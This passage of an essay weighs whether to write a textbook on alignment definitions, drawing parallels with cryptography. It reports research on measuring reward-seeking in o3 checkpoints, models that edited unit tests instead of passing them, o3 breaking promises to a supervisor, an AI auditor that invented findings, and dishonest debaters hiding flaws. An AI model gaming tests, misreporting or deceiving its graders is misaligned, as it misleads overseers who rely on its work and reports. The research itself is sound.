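This time the counterexample is a good model, one that only wants to help users. It may take the grader's preference as a clue to what users prefer, and change its code for their sake. Højmark and colleagues ran into a similar problem in early trials. They trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents claiming that EU law required a certain style. The model concluded that the leadership must support EU law, and adopted the style.

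The fifth proposal uses two copies of the model. One copy learns that the grader prefers style f and the developers prefer the opposite, and the other copy learns the reverse. Let R₁ be how often the first copy uses f and R₂ how often the second does. The model passes if the gap

R₁ − R₂

is no larger than some small number. This has the same form as a cryptographic advantage. Following the grader can no longer be a way of serving the developers, because they want the opposite.

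If f is a style of quotation marks, a model that always uses double quotation marks meets this definition with a gap of zero, but it might still break a promise in order to please its grader. A student therefore asks for a small gap for every style and every task. Cryptographers also make claims about every adversary, and they can prove them because one reduction covers all adversaries. Nobody in the class knows how to do this for a trained model, so experiments could show that a model fails the new definition but could never establish that it meets it.

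Worse, a model that would do anything for its grader still passes if it doesn't recall the documents while coding, because its two copies behave alike. In early experiments, Højmark and colleagues found that models could answer direct questions about the documents but often failed to use them in a task.

The obvious fix is to require that the model really believe the documents, but that is hard to check. If we count a belief as real only when it changes the model's choice of style, we can never apply the definition to a model that rightly ignores its grader. If we rely on the model's answers to direct questions, the forgetful model passes again. The class needs a test of belief that doesn't depend on the behaviour in question and still works on a model that suspects somebody planted the belief. The lesson has to end with this problem open, because Højmark and colleagues don't have such a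 test either.

### How researchers measure it now

Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a matter of degree, measured on a particular kind of task, and set no threshold. Bellare and Rogaway similarly gave each adversary a number without saying when a cipher becomes secure.

They applied the two-copy method to checkpoints (saved versions) from a training run of OpenAI's o3 model that included no safety training. In one test, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but then can only finish its task by using it. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

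| What the documents said | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| The grader rewards finishing the task, and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
| The reverse | 24% | 9% |
| Gap | 16 points | 78 points |
| Gap in log-odds | 0.7 | 4.2 |

The log-odds of a rate R are ln(R/(1 − R)). Højmark and colleagues prefer them for comparing coding styles, because a rate that starts near 0 or 100 percent has little room to move.

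They also used 14 coding tests and three minor matters of style, such as single or double quotation marks. On average, the later checkpoints sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law. When the documents set two of those three against each other, the gap changed much less. This suggests that training made the model more responsive to graders, rather than to authority in general.

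To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three copies of an open model, one to please users, one to please graders and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right loyalty each time. On the other three tests, the model trained to please users seemed to lean slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to how they trained that model, which is plausible, since the original model already favoured graders.

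The o3 result comes from a single training run, and the researchers had to revise the documents and the training recipe many times before the method worked reliably. They write that when the method finds no gap in a new model, it is unclear whether the model ignores its grader or did not learn from the documents.

### Which properties imply which

Chosen-ciphertext security implies chosen-plaintext security, but the reverse is not true. The best comparable result in the study of reward is Meinke's set of four cases, which distinguishes reward hacking from reward-seeking.

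The two may still tend to occur together. Højmark and colleagues tested two models that Redwood Research had trained with rewards for passing unit tests. Both had learned to edit the tests instead. On one coding style, the average gap in the grader's favour was 86 points for one model, compared with 33 for the version without this training. For the other model, it was 15 points, compared with 2. Two cases can't establish a general rule, and nobody has proved one.

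A theory of training might supply such rules. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. The researchers hope that people who now argue about these pressures in words will be able to compare numbers.

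*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies a formula from evolutionary biology, the Price equation, to the same question. Suppose half of a model's answers involve reasoning about the grader, and 60 percent of those are correct, against 40 percent of the others. We reward only correct answers. In the simplest model of selection, each kind of answer becomes more common in proportion to its average reward, so the share that involves reasoning about the grader becomes

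(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.6

The Price equation gives the same change, 0.05/0.5 = 0.1, by dividing the covariance of reward and trait by the average reward. Reasoning about the grader has risen from 50 to 60 percent, although we never rewarded it. Real training methods don't follow this rule exactly, but in a toy model trained with GRPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method, an unrewarded trait also rose when it correlated with better answers and fell when it correlated with worse ones. A trait that appeared in no answer couldn't change.

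A textbook could use this to separate two claims that a beginner might confuse: that developers never rewarded a trait, and that training didn't strengthen it.

The toy model in *Physics of RL* suggests a further hypothesis, that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. In the model, the rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied the training has to be before it takes over, roughly following a power law. Van der Weij and colleagues' framework also predicts that variety favours strategies that work across many tasks. However, all these theories start from a trait that somebody can already recognise and count, so a class would need more than the theories.

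### A theorem about debate

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed having two AI systems debate an answer too complicated for a person to check. The debaters break the question into smaller and smaller questions until a person can judge one directly. Irving and colleagues proved that this works if both debaters have unlimited computing power.

Without that assumption, a dishonest debater can hide a flaw where nobody can find it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from cryptography. One debater, Alice, claims that a large number is prime when it is the product of two secret primes. She divides all the smaller numbers into ranges and claims that no range contains a factor. The other debater, Bob, can run a fast test to show that the number isn't prime, so he knows that some range contains a factor, but he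 would have to factor the number to say which one.

In prover-estimator debate, Bob instead assigns a probability to each of Alice's subclaims, and Alice has to point out where he is wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob, using not much more computation than Alice, can choose probabilities that she can't distinguish from the truth. This is Goldreich's computational indistinguishability in a new setting. But the guarantee holds only on average over many questions, and Bob's winning strategy may depend on Alice's.

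Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, removed both limitations with a simpler protocol:

1. Alice answers the question, breaks it into subclaims, and says which of them are true. A rule agreed in advance must turn these answers into her answer to the whole question.
2. Bob calculates how easily errors in the subclaims could overturn her answer. If the argument is too fragile, Alice loses.
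3. Otherwise Bob picks a subclaim at random, and Alice has to defend her answer to it in the same way.
4. After d rounds, a human judges the last subclaim. Alice wins if the human agrees with her.

Suppose Alice and Bob want to know whether most of 103 published studies support a certain claim, and Alice says that 68 do. If fewer than half do, at most 51 support it, so Alice is wrong about at least 17 of her 68. If Bob checks one of the 68 at random, he has at least a 17/68, or 1/4, chance of finding an error. If Alice had said that 52 studies support the claim, a single error could overturn her answer, and Bob might have only a 1 in 52 chance of finding it.

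The general measure of fragility is fractional block sensitivity, written ρ. To calculate it, we give each subclaim a weight so that every set of errors that would overturn Alice's answer has a total weight of at least 1. Then ρ is the smallest possible sum of the weights over all subclaims. In the example, each of the 68 studies gets a weight of 1/17 and the other subclaims get 0, so ρ = 4.

Bob picks subclaims with probabilities proportional to these weights. If Alice's answer is wrong, correcting her errors would overturn it, so the errors have a total weight of at least 1 and Bob hits one of them with probability at least 1/ρ. Alice then has to defend another wrong answer in the next round, where the same reasoning applies. The theorem is that if Alice's original answer is wrong, whatever strategy she uses,

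Pr[Alice loses] ≥ 1/ρᵈ

Here ρ is the maximum fragility the protocol allows in any round. An honest Alice always wins if she can break the question down within that limit and answer every subclaim correctly.

With ρ = 4 and three rounds, a single debate exposes a wrong answer with probability at least 1/64. As with Goldreich's graph-colouring protocol, repetition raises this chance, and it reaches 99 percent after about 300 debates. That takes about 300 human judgements, while checking the whole argument would take more than a million if every question splits into 103 subclaims.

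Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it uses the human only as a source of answers. If every step has a ρ of 4, any such protocol that is right 99 percent of the time needs at least 63 judgements.

Unlike most theorems in cryptography, this one doesn't rely on an unproven assumption that some problem is hard, but it does make doubtful assumptions about people and arguments. It assumes the human has a fixed yes-or-no answer to each small question, and it treats that answer as the truth. If a subclaim misleads the human, the protocol can reward Alice for repeating the mistake.

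Many true statements also have only fragile arguments. A proof with a thousand necessary steps has a ρ of 1,000, because one bad step ruins it. Alice's argument about prime numbers has the same structure, so the protocol rejects it unless the limit on ρ is very high. The protocol can't distinguish her argument from an honest one that is equally fragile, so it has to reject both.

The theorem shows that honesty is the best strategy in the debate, but it doesn't show that training will find that strategy or what the model will do outside debates. Alice may be honest only because honesty wins. She would then be acting to please her judge, which is what the class was trying to rule out.

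### Assumptions, exercises and corrections

Factoring suits a textbook partly because anyone can choose a large number and try to factor it. Outsiders would find it much harder to test whether human judges are reliable enough for a debate protocol, or whether o3's training made it seek reward, since OpenAI controls the checkpoints.

An outsider can repeat the o3 experiment on a different model. While taking ARENA, a technical course in AI safety, vigji tried this with Olmo 3 in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (2026). Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on automatically checkable tasks. The effect didn't appear. vigji answers the title's question with "No", but that may be premature, because Højmark and colleagues had to adjust the documents repeatedly before their method worked. vigji released the code, the documents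 and every test result, so other people can look for the reason the effect didn't appear. This may be the nearest thing alignment has to public attempts at breaking an assumption, though it is only one attempt.

The best source of exercises with right answers may be models in which somebody has planted a fault. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, used such exercises to train an AI auditor. The auditor questions a model whose hidden instructions give it some undesirable behaviour, and tries to identify that behaviour. Rosu and Wang wrote the instructions, so they know the right answer.

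Even so, the exercises were hard to mark. Under two simple scoring methods, the auditor learned to invent alarming findings or state conclusions it hadn't established. Rosu and Wang got better results when a judge compared two investigations of the same model. They also had to include models with nothing planted, to keep the auditor from finding faults everywhere. A teacher would need to include such models too, because students who know that every model in the exercise has a fault will always report one.

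Debate also has a good example of public correction. An early version of Brown-Cohen and colleagues' paper defined stability, their term for an argument that isn't too fragile, in a way that made the main theorem wrong. The definition limited changes in the conditional probabilities of subclaims, but it needed to limit changes in each subclaim's overall probability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, three of the present authors, found and fixed the error, and a footnote in the July 2026 revision explains it. In October the three published the newer protocol with Jonah Brown-Cohen. It uses fractional block sensitivity, which turned out to be equivalent to the corrected definition of stability.

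### Whether to write definitions down now

One objection to writing a textbook now is that it might teach the wrong definition as settled. For example, the idea of reward-seeking is still in dispute. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that people haven't defined the category carefully enough. On this view, anyone who looks only for models motivated by reward will miss similar motivations that are at least about as likely and carry different risks.

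In *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, Betley (2026) thinks the field's current vocabulary for language models is probably holding back alignment science. Betley prefers to describe models in terms of "cognitive patterns", computations inside a model that influence its actions and can gain or lose influence during training. If Betley is right, a textbook that uses the current vocabulary could teach students to overlook what matters.

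Precise definitions can also draw people to unimportant problems. Rogaway worked on defining entity authentication, in which Alice confirms that she has just been talking to Bob. The problem was popular, but he thought it almost pointless, because Bob may already have left and Alice has gained nothing that helps her continue the conversation. He says such pointlessness bothers people less than it should.

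Authors could start with an incomplete draft, as Goldreich, Bellare and Rogaway all did. Rogaway expects first attempts at a complex definition to contain poor choices or plain errors, but thinks these don't greatly reduce the value of a good one. He is discussing research papers, though, whose readers are used to arguing with definitions. Students are more likely to accept what they read, so their notes should identify the definitions people still dispute and include the best counterexamples. Revisions also help only the readers who see them, as Goldreich's printed volumes show.

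A precise definition is also easier to refute. Chen, Li and Xun could show that the old definition of stability was wrong because it was exact enough for a theorem to fail. Nobody can refute a loose description of reward hacking this way, because its defenders can always say they meant something slightly different. Rogaway says that the first person to define a complicated security goal usually breaks all the existing schemes for it easily. Precise definitions could help alignment in the same way, because a developer who claims that a model doesn't seek reward would have to say what would count against the claim.

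Another objection is that models change too quickly for definitions to last. Højmark and colleagues are unsure whether their method will work on more capable models, which might notice the planted beliefs and hide their real preferences. Cryptographers kept their definitions separate from particular ciphers, so the definition of a secure block cipher still applied after AES replaced DES. The debate theorem is also safe from this objection, since it doesn't refer to any particular model. The objection is stronger for reward-seeking. The class could define what it means for a model to believe something about its grader only by describing how researchers plant and test the belief, so if that method stops working, the definition stops working too.

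Some people would also prefer several approaches to compete, and a popular textbook might favour one of them. Rogaway wants rival models in cryptography to compete for space at the same conferences, and researchers to study how they are related. That still requires each approach to have precise definitions, because we can't work out how two vague ideas are related. A text could print rival definitions of reward-seeking next to each other, with an example of an AI model that meets one and fails the other.

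These arguments support writing a chapter on debate now, with exact definitions, a protocol, a matching lower bound, an instructive error, and problems students could solve on paper. For reward-seeking, the objections are stronger than the replies. A chapter that defined reward-seeking as the gap between two copies would teach a measurement whose null results its inventors don't yet trust.

### A collection of experiments

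Teachers could instead collect experiments for students to reproduce, as Harvard's students did for their midterm. An experiment can serve as an exemplar in Kuhn's sense. Students can measure how far two copies of a model differ without first settling what "reward-seeking" means. A collection is also easier to update than a theory, since a teacher can replace one experiment without rewriting the rest.

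The o3 and Olmo experiments would make a good pair for such a collection because their results seem to conflict. Students couldn't rerun the o3 experiment, which required OpenAI's private checkpoints and 36 separately trained models for each checkpoint. They could rerun the Olmo experiment and try to find out why its result was different. One exercise would be to train a copy of Olmo to please its grader and see whether the method detects this habit. If the method misses it, the original result is weak evidence about Olmo. If the method detects it, vigji's "No" becomes more convincing, though a planted habit may be easier to detect than one that develops during ordinary training.

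Without definitions, however, students can't easily tell whether two experiments measure the same thing. Three experiments on "reward-seeking" might measure how often a model mentions its grader, how often it cheats, and the gap between two copies of it. The class's counterexamples show that a model can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. Each experiment should therefore come with an exact statement of what it measures and an example of a model that would give a misleading result. Teachers who write these statements will be drafting definitions, which they can test on real models before the definitions go into a textbook.
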